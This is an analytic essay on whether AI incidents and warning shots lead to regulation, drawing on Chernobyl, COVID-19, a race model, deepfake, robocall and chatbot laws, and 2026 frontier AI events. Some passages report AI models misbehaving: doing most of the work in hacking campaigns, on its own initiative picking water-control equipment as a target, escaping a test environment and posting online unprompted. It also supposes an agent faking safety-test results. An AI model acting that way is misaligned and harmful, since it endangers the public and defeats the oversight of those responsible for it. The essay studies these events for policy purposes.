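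The number of laws passed after a disaster is a poor measure of learning, as the US response to COVID-19 shows. DeLeo and colleagues count eleven laws that Congress passed in response to the pandemic between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. All of them dealt with the immediate emergency, and none changed existing policies or institutions to prevent a similar crisis. DeLeo and colleagues were writing during the pandemic, so they could not rule out that Congress would learn more later.

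### Five conditions, and the disasters nobody remembers

Five conditions help to explain why some of these warnings led to international agreements faster than others.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already existed | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the UN environment programme | Partly, as the WHO had weak powers |
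| People agreed on the cause | Yes | Yes | Partly, as the theory was strong but unproven | No, its origin is still disputed |
| Harm crossed borders | No | Yes | Yes, potentially | Yes |
| Political incentives favoured cooperation | No | Yes | Yes, once industry had substitutes | No, countries competed for vaccines and traded blame |
| A solution was ready | Yes, but a domestic one | Yes, experts could draft it quickly | Yes | Partly |
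| **International result** | No treaty | Two conventions within five months | A strong treaty about two years after the discovery | A weak treaty after more than three years of talks |

Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matters most. Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in its severity, its secrecy and its effect on other countries, and any of these could explain the treaties. It is also easy to conclude in hindsight, once a treaty exists, that incentives favoured cooperation. The conditions do not reliably lead to binding agreements either. Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the IAEA was available, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

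*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, arrives at a similar list of conditions from a partly different set of crises. It stresses how leaders describe the event, whether somebody has legitimate authority to decide, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether incentives line up. The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions well. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond.

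Solutions can be ready long before governments adopt them. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led draft to phase down HFCs, the gases that had replaced many CFCs. The draft was complete years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

None of this gives a success rate, because people mostly remember the disasters that changed something. A study that starts with all disasters is more useful for estimating one. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) examَines 85 countries that had rated their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 to 5. It compares the number of floods, storms and other natural disasters in each country between 2007 and 2011, along with the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected, with the country's own long-term average. It then looks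 at how the country's policies changed over the following four years.

Most countries reported some progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve more than the others. The relationship between disasters and progress was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. This held with different baselines and after adjusting for national income, starting scores and type of disaster. One possible reason is that a country recovering from a flood spends its money on rebuilding.

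Results varied widely around the average. Chile and Japan both had disasters that were unusually deadly for them, but Chile reported a big improvement and Japan reported almost none. Governments also scored themselves. And because floods are familiar, officials may learn less from another one than from the first serious accident with a new technology. Still, anyone who expects an AI disaster to produce better policy should explain why AI would be different.

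Nate Soares took a pessimistic view in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), and much of the discussion below his post concerned COVID-19. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the pandemic is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. That fits CFCs once substitutes existed, but it suggests that advanced AI would be hard to ban, because many companies and governments want it very much.

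A third commenter, elifland, estimated the odds of each step between a warning and a useful response. He gave a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, and a 35% chance that they would then have enough influence to get it carried out, which makes the chance of both about one in six. He put the chance that the plan would then make the difference between disaster and a good future at only 5%. These are quick guesses, but they show how fast the odds fall when several steps must all succeed.

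Two AI safety researchers in the same discussion, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, expected a warning to influence mainly AI companies rather than governments. Anthropic's quick search of its own records after the Hugging Face break-in partly supports their view. A company can respond much faster than a parliament because fewer people have to agree, but it can also reverse its decision just as fast.

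### Would an AI disaster pass the test?

In 2026, supporters of a halt to the development of superintelligence proposed eight criteria for judging a possible warning before it happens:

1. **Likely:** the event could plausibly occur.
2. **Timely:** it comes early enough for a response to work.
3. **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
4. **Sudden:** the harm comes within a short period, so people don't get used to it.
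5. **Unexpected:** it goes beyond what people already thought plausible.
6. **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI played an important part, whether or not it did.
7. **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development.
8. **Available response:** a credible policy is ready, with well-placed people to promote it.

A terrorist could plausibly cause a pandemic with help from an AI model, because models can already help more people do dangerous work with pathogens, and safeguards against this are imperfect. Such a pandemic might not lead to timely action on AI. If it were severe, it could keep governments busy for years while AI development continued at nearly the same speed as before.

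Such a warning would certainly be visceral, and most people would not expect it, but it is less clear whether it would be sudden. COVID-19 spread over weeks, and officials knew about it before the public did, so DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it does not fit the classic definition of a focusing event.

Attribution would be the first major obstacle. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and about where the 1918 flu began. Investigators would have to show both that somebody made the pathogen and that AI gave important help. An AI company's records of the conversations might provide evidence, but only if the company had kept them and was willing to share them. The terrorist could spread the questions over several accounts and models, or run an open-weight model at home, where no company would have a record.

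If AI helped cause a disease outbreak, the backlash against it might be weak, because researchers would probably also use AI to develop a vaccine, and AI would get credit for it. Money would go to better disease monitoring, some of it run by AI. Proposals such as screening orders for synthetic DNA already exist, but they do not limit AI development.

An AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure does better on several criteria. It is likely, since hackers have attacked such systems for years without AI and now have capable AI agents to help them. It could also come early, because it does not require an AI that could escape human control.

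Past cyberattacks suggest that the more an attack disrupts daily life, the stronger the impression it makes on the public. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, hit the company's billing systems rather than the pipeline's controls, and the company shut the pipeline down itself. Drivers panicked and queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

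Each attack would be sudden, but a long series of attacks, each slightly worse than the last, might not feel sudden. After years of warnings and films on the subject, few people would be surprised unless the damage was exceptional or AI did something experts had thought it couldn't do. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and investigators had not confirmed whether AI was involved. Identifying the cause should usually be easier than in a pandemic, though, because AI agents can leave traces such as code that changes faster than a person could type. A developer may also recognise its own model's work.

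The attack would probably not cause much backlash against AI. Companies would argue that defenders need AI as good as the attackers', and if a hostile state was responsible, people would direct most of their anger at that state. There would at least be ways to respond. In the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants discussed strengthening vulnerable systems, restricting access to the model, and using the crisis to secure funding for lasting preparation.

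The backlash criterion is based on the policy view that the right response to a warning is to restrain AI development. Someone who thinks society should mainly become more resilient would instead ask whether the event leads people to invest in protection. By that standard, the infrastructure attack could be a very good warning.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 is an encouraging precedent. The malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. According to Chatham House, Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, although very little changed internationally. If the attackers had used AI, people who want to halt AI development would count this response as a failure because nobody would have slowed development, while people who want society to become more resilient would count it as a success for Britain.

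Supporters of resilience would also rate the pandemic higher as a warning, because attribution matters less to them. Clean indoor air and stockpiled masks help against a virus whether it spread from an animal or was released deliberately. But their main worry would then be how little governments have prepared since COVID-19, despite having an overwhelming reason to invest in protection.

Whether to count protection as a success, or only restraint, depends on the danger. Like the adaptation buffer, protection helps mainly against misuse, whereas supporters of a halt worry most about misaligned systems. Counting only restraint would also misjudge some responses to past accidents. The two conventions that followed Chernobyl would count as failures, though they filled a real gap, while Three Mile Island would score well because it turned many Americans against nuclear power.

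### How a warning can speed up a race

A warning could make matters worse if rivals respond by trying to finish first. Tan (2026) models this worry mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025. In the model, two identical players, such as the United States and China, each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

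AGI is worth *V* if it works as intended, which happens with probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The leader pays an investment cost *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

**leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I***

**follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D***

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

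For example, suppose *V* is 40, *I* is 10, π is 80% and the follower gets nothing. A warning then convinces both players that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought.

| | Before the warning (*D* = 200) | After the warning (*D* = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | −18 | −58 |
| Follower's payoff | −40 | −80 |
| Advantage of leading | 22 | 22 |
| Advantage of leading if the rival's AGI has only a 70% chance of working | 42 | 62 |

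The warning raises the stakes but doesn't change the advantage of leading. Both players expect to lose, and both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI. But each would rather lose 18 than 40, so they race. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region".

The last row shows how a warning can speed up the race. If each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, then the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason each has to build AGI first. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their efforts roughly this way.

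The result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy AGI anyway. The follower's payoff assumes the rival has already deployed, so waiting cannot prevent the catastrophe. If waiting instead carries some chance that neither side deploys, an outcome worth 0 to both, the warning can change the decision. In the example with equally safe systems, waiting is better only if that chance is above 55% before the warning, or above 27.5% after it. So the same warning slows the race if each side has some reason to expect restraint from the other.

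Tan discusses a more hopeful 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the United States and China could still come to trust each other's restraint, which verification would help them do. Tan expects inspections to calm the early stages of a race but warns that they could cause a sprint at the end, when the side that is behind learns that its rival has nearly finished.

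Tan also treats a warning as evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be, but it might instead be evidence of how likely one is. A developer whose own model has just broken into another company has learned that its safeguards failed, and may find it harder to believe that it is more responsible than its competitors. In Tan's model, that belief is why a warning makes a developer hurry.

The incentive to race also depends on the size of the prize. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which may be wrong if rivals can copy AGI within months. If the follower could count on half the value, leading would bring no advantage. A warning could therefore still slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by signing a treaty to share the profits.

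Tan also proposes a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the incentive to deploy too early, and no company or country could pay that if *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe. But in his model even a smaller deposit would raise the point at which deploying first becomes worthwhile.

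## How harms from released AI products have changed the law

The race in Tan's model involves systems that nobody has deployed yet, but most of the rules that have followed real harm from AI concern phone calls, photographs and chatbots. Anyone could use the AI products involved, and the people they hurt could complain. If broad deployment gives a society useful warnings, we would expect lawmakers to have learned from cases like these.

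### A president's voice on the phone

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, and a street magician said Kramer had hired him to make the recording with AI.

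The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, responded within 18 days. Its ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), classified a cloned voice as an "artificial or prerecorded voice" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore need the recipient's consent before using one, except in emergencies or where the FCC has made an exemption.

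The FCC could act this quickly because it had already done most of the work. It had opened an inquiry in November 2023 and said then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 law. On 16 January, a few days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated voice as artificial. No commenter disagreed. The ruling mentions New Hampshire only in a footnote, though one commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, described the calls in a separate statement. The FCC's chair announced her proposal on 31 January, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*, so the calls may well have brought the decision forward, but they probably had little effect on its content.

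*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a legal alert, points out that automated calls using AI voices remain lawful under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, although some headlines called them illegal after the ruling. The FCC did not need the new ruling to punish Kramer. It proposed a $6 million fine (FCC, 2024) because he had faked the caller's number, which would have been an offence even if the voice had been a human impressionist's. The company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

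NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He had told the jurors that he organised the calls to warn about the dangers of AI. If that is true, the calls were a deliberate warning shot, although Kramer had also worked for one of Biden's rivals in the primary.

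The rule has become less secure since then. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that federal trial courts do not have to accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 law (Pierce Atwood, *FCC 'Deletes' TCPA Regulations Following Supreme Court and Eleventh Circuit Rulings*). A judge could now reject the FCC's view that a cloned voice is an artificial one, though the law's wording makes this unlikely. Consumer lawyers at NCLC expect the uncertainty to hurt both callers and the people who sue them, because neither side can rely on the FCC's past rulings.

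A more direct challenge came on 31 August 2026, when Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices on mobile phones without consent. Callers could ring each number up to three times in 30 days and would have to offer an opt-out. The group argues that the present rules restrict political speech and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. In ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns of "a huge opportunity for abuse" so close to an election. Laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but the consent rule stops a misleading call before anyone hears it. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the petition was still pending on 20 October,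 two weeks before the midterm elections. The FCC was considering this exemption less than three years after it responded to the fake Biden calls.

### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 2 October 2023, 14-year-old Elliston Berry woke up to messages from a friend about photos of her on social media. A student at her Texas high school had used AI to turn an innocent Instagram picture into a fake nude, she recalled in FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*. Her mother tried for months to get Snapchat to remove the images, then contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz. In remarks collected by Capitol Releases, Cruz later complained that it "should not take a sitting senator" to get a picture taken down.

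Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. Berry appeared with Cruz at the Capitol to support it, according to WTOP's *Teen says classmate's 'deepfakes' turned her photos into nudes* (2024), and victims testified at a hearing in Dallas the same month. The Senate passed the bill unanimously that December. The Dallas Express reported that Cruz called Berry and another teenager, Francesca Mani of New Jersey, "two of the driving forces" behind the vote. But the House did not pass the bill before the congressional term ended, so the Senate had to pass it again in 2025. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, more than 19 months after Berry found out about the images.

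Berry's case gave the bill a memorable story, but Representative Joseph Morelle had already introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes in May 2023, and Congress had debated bills on real intimate images for years before that.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare for this requirement. It took effect on 19 May 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing it, and by then Berry had been waiting for more than two and a half years.

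The Act deals mainly with the sharing of images. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI 'Revenge Porn'*, the bill's Senate sponsors described it as "narrowly tailored" to avoid restricting lawful speech. The limits of this approach became clear when the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from a person in a photo. The FTC told the companies that they appeared to be breaking the Act because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images from their platforms. It did not accuse them of breaking the Act by offering the tools. A company could therefore meet the objection by adding a working removal process and continue to sell the tool, unless another law forbids it.

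### Teenagers who confided in chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that the product had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide.

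California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after the lawsuit, and Garcia testified in support of it. While the legislature was considering the bill, a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October, about 20 months after Setzer's death, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

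SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue, a form of feedback that New York's RAISE Act does not provide.

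On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a much stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Developers can't easily guarantee that about a language model. Newsom said he agreed with the bill's aim but feared it would in effect ban minors from using such products altogether.

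Other authorities also responded in 2025. New York's law on AI companions, which also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users, took effect in November. The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of their chatbots on children. Raine's father and Garcia testified in the US Senate in September, and in October two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

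The cause is harder to establish in these cases than in the robocall cases. A teenager in distress may turn to a chatbot because of problems that began elsewhere, and a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the conversations. But parents, journalists and legislators could read what the chatbot had said. Lawmakers evidently thought that was enough to justify requiring a crisis procedure, which would be sensible even if chatbots had caused none of the deaths.

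### Grok's images and the laws already waiting

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos that other people had posted. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, including some pictures of children. This happened a few months before American platforms had to start removing such images on request.

Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. California's attorney general began investigating xAI, which develops Grok. X restricted the feature in mid-January, before any of these investigations had ended.

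The quickest legal changes relied on laws and bills that had already been written. In 2025, the British Parliament had made it a crime to create non-consensual sexual images, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. They now promised to do so without delay. In Washington, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make sexual deepfakes of them. It had passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The EU took longer, but the law that postponed parts of its AI Act in July 2026 also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, this ban applies to the tools themselves.

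| Harm | Main rule that followed | Delay | Did a proposal already exist? | Did officials cite the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | FCC ruling that AI voices require consent | 18 days | Yes, in the FCC's own inquiry | Yes, in a footnote and a commissioner's statement |
| Deepfakes of Elliston Berry, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Over 19 months, and a further year for platforms' duties | Yes, related bills | Yes, prominently |
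| Deaths of teenagers who used chatbots, from February 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | About 20 months after the first death | The bill came after the first death but before the second | Yes, and a victim's mother testified |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | A British offence and an EU ban | Weeks in Britain, about seven months in the EU | Yes in Britain, where Parliament had already approved the offence | Yes |

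Having a legal text ready made the biggest difference to how quickly officials responded, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest. When they had to start with a new bill, as with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the response took more than a year and a half, even though hardly anyone opposed the Act in public. At the present pace of AI progress, several generations of models can come out in that time.

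### Two hacking cases that changed little

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do some 80 to 90% of the work in a series of break-ins. The report made front pages, and many people in AI policy expected it to change the debate. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), Washington's biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum computing and cloud services. By early 2026, journalists had turned to other stories.

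The second case did far more damage and received less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI carried out roughly three quarters of the attack. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers, government employees and victims of domestic violence, and took administrative control of the systems that run the state of Jalisco's computers. In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a breach of a large Mexican water utility. Claude identified the equipment that controls the water as a valuable target on its own initiative and worked out a possible route to it. The attackers had not set out to reach this equipment, and the attempt failed.

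It may be too early to say that the two hacking cases changed nothing. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law almost 20 months after the deepfakes, and SB 243 almost 20 months after Setzer's death. The same delay after Anthropic's report would end in the summer of 2027. But by this stage in both earlier cases, legislators had at least introduced a bill about the harm. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, published in August 2026, found no comparable effort after either hacking case.

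### Does it matter who raises the alarm?

The essay is about why the Hugging Face break-in alarmed officials in the summer of 2026 when many similar events had not. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the leaders of a congressional subcommittee had summoned its chief executive to a briefing, and fifteen state attorneys general had demanded that the company preserve its records. Yet Anthropic had disclosed in April that Claude Mythos Preview could escape from a test environment, and that the model had once posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July, the security company Sysdig had described what appeared to be the first extortion attack run entirely by an AI agent.

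The essay tentatively suggests that people notice an event when somebody with authority says it matters. OpenAI and Anthropic published prominent accounts of the break-ins in July. By contrast, the April escape appeared in the middle of a 244-page document, and only specialist publications covered the extortion attack. The details of the Mexican breach came from little-known security firms, and Anthropic never published a separate report on it.

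The hacking campaign of November 2025 does not fit this explanation well. Anthropic did everything the essay recommends. It published a dedicated report, said plainly that the event was important and got onto the front pages, but very little followed. An announcement from a leading company may get attention for a few weeks, but something else has to turn that attention into a rule. The July break-ins were also more serious in one respect, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote, because OpenAI's model had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Officials may have been reacting to that, or to the fact that no human attacker was directing the models.

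The cases that did change the law fit the explanation even less well. No AI company told the public that Grok's images or Setzer's death was a turning point. Berry was a schoolgirl whose family could not get an answer from Snapchat. Senator Cruz eventually supported her, but every harm that leads to a law needs an official to take it up. If any official counts as the voice of authority, no new law could disprove the explanation.

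Three rival explanations are that the public could identify the victims, that AI's part in the harm was clear, and that a cheap remedy was available.

| Case | Did the developer present it as a major warning? | Could the public identify victims? | Was AI's part clear? | Was there a cheap remedy? | Did a rule follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls | No | Partly, since everyone knew whose voice it was | Yes | Yes | Yes |
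| Deepfakes of Berry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teenagers' deaths | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's images | No | Yes, some spoke publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking campaign reported in November 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Only partly | No, by August 2026 |
| Breach of Mexican agencies | No | No | Yes | Only partly | No, by August 2026 |

How clearly a harm could be attributed to AI does not explain which harms changed the law. Investigators knew that AI had done most of the work in both hacking cases, whereas the companies and the families disagreed about the chatbots' part in the teenagers' deaths. Some attribution may still be necessary, since nobody would have written SB 243 if the chat transcripts had been lost.

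All six cases in the table had identifiable victims and easy remedies, so the table cannot show which matters more. California's decisions on two bills in October 2025 suggest that the remedy does. SB 243 and AB 1064 drew on the cases of the same victims, and the same legislature passed both. On the same day, the governor signed SB 243, which required notices and a crisis procedure, and vetoed AB 1064, which might have taken a popular product away from millions of teenagers. School shootings also suggest that the remedy matters more, since their victims are just as easy to identify but the remedies are divisive.

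Hacking has no remedy as simple as a 48-hour deadline for removing a picture. It is already a crime, so legislators cannot respond by banning it. They could restrict coding agents, which many companies depend on, or pay to secure old government computers, which is expensive and slow. Requiring developers to report serious misuse would have cost fairly little, but Congress did not pass such a requirement after either case. A low-cost remedy therefore seems to become law only when people demand it. In the Mexican case, the people with the most reason to demand one lived in a different country from the companies whose models the attacker had used.

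Six cases chosen because people still talk about them can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. The essay's idea may still be right about the narrower question of why officials notice one hacking incident and ignore another when all the victims are organisations.

### What incident databases can show

*Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) is one of the few attempts to study the link between AI incidents and regulation systematically. Giampiero Lupo, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, compared three public databases of AI cases with 108 sets of ethical guidelines and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The databases were the AI Incident Database (2,052 reports), AIAAIC (871 cases) and a world map of AI systems (430 cases).

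The cases in AIAAIC overlapped considerably with the Commission's high-risk list. Government was the second most affected sector in AIAAIC, with over a fifth of the cases, and about 40% of those involved the police. The Commission's proposal listed several police and welfare uses of AI as high-risk, while fewer than 2% of the ethical guidelines addressed AI in public administration. Lupo thinks the list may have been influenced by the much-discussed case of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics accused it of bias against an ethnic minority.

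Lupo concludes that his analysis confirms a link between incidents and regulation, but an overlap between the two is weak evidence that one led to the other. The Commission's officials could have thought of policing without reading about any incidents. Lupo writes that his paper cannot assess how much real incidents in government influenced the proposal, and some of his findings count against such an influence. AIAAIC contained only 11 cases from the justice system, yet the proposal regulated AI in courts strictly, which suggests that its drafters were anticipating harm. He also notes that self-driving cars caused many incidents but were missing from the high-risk list. The EU regulates vehicle safety through separate laws, so their absence is weak evidence about what the Commission had learned.

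Databases like these help people find cases and see that the same fault occurs in different places. In AIAAIC, discrimination appeared in 56% of the 25 sectors, so a ministry about to introduce AI in courts can learn from what went wrong in hospitals. The databases cannot show how often AI fails, because nobody records how many times it worked. Volunteers submit the entries, mostly from press coverage, and Lupo rates the databases' quality and reliability as moderate. On the world map, 75% of the entries described harmful AI and 22% beneficial AI, which probably reflects what newspapers prefer to report.

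*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares AI incident databases with aviation, where investigators examine the wreckage and the cockpit recordings. Nobody investigates most AI incidents this way, and critics cited in the paper say that press reports contain too little detail to help developers avoid repeating a failure. Lupo's study describes seven air accidents between 1976 and 2001 that killed 1,460 people and in which language problems between pilots and controllers played a part. The UN's aviation agency used an analysis of these accidents to justify a language test for pilots and controllers on international flights. Newspaper articles about seven crashes on different continents might never have revealed the pattern. Even with good investigators, countries had until March 2011 to comply, almost 35 years after the first accident.

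Newer statistical work on journalism and AI regulation has not settled the question either. A better test would pick incidents from a database at random and check two or three years later whether any bill, ruling or official investigation had cited them. Nohrstedt and colleagues did something similar for floods and storms and found almost no effect on policy. The test would probably find little effect for AI too, since most of the hundreds of cases in these databases never became famous. But legislators may respond to a type of harm after the tenth case without citing the first nine, and a count of citations would miss the influence of those earlier cases.

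### Narrow rules for the harm people saw

The rules that followed these four harms are narrow. One covers artificial voices on the phone, another covers intimate images, and a third covers companion chatbots. The United States still has no single law even on deepfakes, so a fake video of a candidate and a fake nude of a schoolgirl fall under different rules, and the rules for the candidate video vary by state.

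Part of the reason is legal. The FCC could interpret a law about phone calls but had no power to write one about AI. Congress has to respect freedom of speech, and a bill limited to intimate images published without consent is much more likely to survive in court than a general ban on deceptive media. Narrow bills are also easier to pass, because senators who disagree about almost everything else in AI policy can still vote to help a 14-year-old get such an image taken down.

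The American rules also put most of the duties on people other than those who train the models. They apply to the caller, the person who publishes the image, the platform that hosts it and the company that operates the chatbot, whether or not it developed the underlying model. Similarly, Lupo recounts that American road safety policy long concentrated on improving roads and drivers. Around 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads, the emphasis shifted to cars that protect people in a crash, with seat belts and later airbags, and more of the responsibility moved to the manufacturers.

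Repeated harm can therefore widen the rules eventually. American medical research is a quicker example than cars. AI Impacts lists three scandals over eight years. In 1964 it emerged that doctors had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent, which led to hearings, lawsuits and review committees at more hospitals. The public learned in 1971 that researchers had infected mentally ill children with hepatitis, and in 1972 of the Tuskegee syphilis study. The National Research Act of 1974 and the reforms that followed led to ethical review of research on people in general, at every institution with federal funding for such work. A series of AI scandals could have the same effect, but the Act came ten years after the first scandal, and AI, unlike those experiments, could become more capable during a delay that long.

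Most of today's broader AI laws were not responses to harm from released products. California's SB 53 became law only two weeks before SB 243, but its supporters were anticipating dangers rather than responding to a child's death or a famous accident. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were partly a response to ChatGPT's launch, which had hurt few people.

The narrow rules will still help against better models. A platform has 48 hours to remove an intimate image whichever system made it, and a call using a cloned voice needs consent however convincing the voice is. But each rule covers only the harm it describes. None of them would apply if an AI agent inside a laboratory faked the results of a safety test, because the agent would not have called anyone, published an image or befriended a teenager.

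## How governments responded to frontier AI events in 2026

The events that unsettled AI policy in Washington in 2026 hurt far fewer people than deepfakes and chatbots had. Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release widely, models broke into other companies' systems during testing, and a researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction. During the same months, the White House issued two executive orders and agreed on voluntary commitments with six companies. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December.

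An event does not cause everything that follows it, and some of the year's bills are older than the incidents their sponsors cite.

### Mythos and the June executive order

In April, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful to release to the general public, and gave access to a small number of companies instead. The main worry was the model's hacking ability, which had been demonstrated but had not yet caused harm. The lawyer Katherine Forrest calls the announcement a first and a wake-up call for many in government (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*).

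Until then, the Trump administration had moved away from AI oversight. On the first day of his second term, the president revoked a Biden-era order that told AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the later change of course to Mythos. Officials expected a working group to consider several kinds of oversight, including a review process like one Britain was developing.

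The White House was divided over Mythos. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and two senior colleagues saw it as a national security emergency, while David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and his allies in venture capital saw it as a competitive asset that needed protection. Officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might become compulsory.

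Even the weakened order nearly failed. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing the next afternoon, but the plan collapsed after a few last-minute phone calls (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). One of the callers was Sacks, according to the law firm Jones Walker. President Trump explained that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China". Tan's race model describes this kind of reasoning, in which fear of a rival outweighs a warning about the technology.

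The president signed the order on 2 June, after a delay that changed little in the text. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the signed version was nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May.

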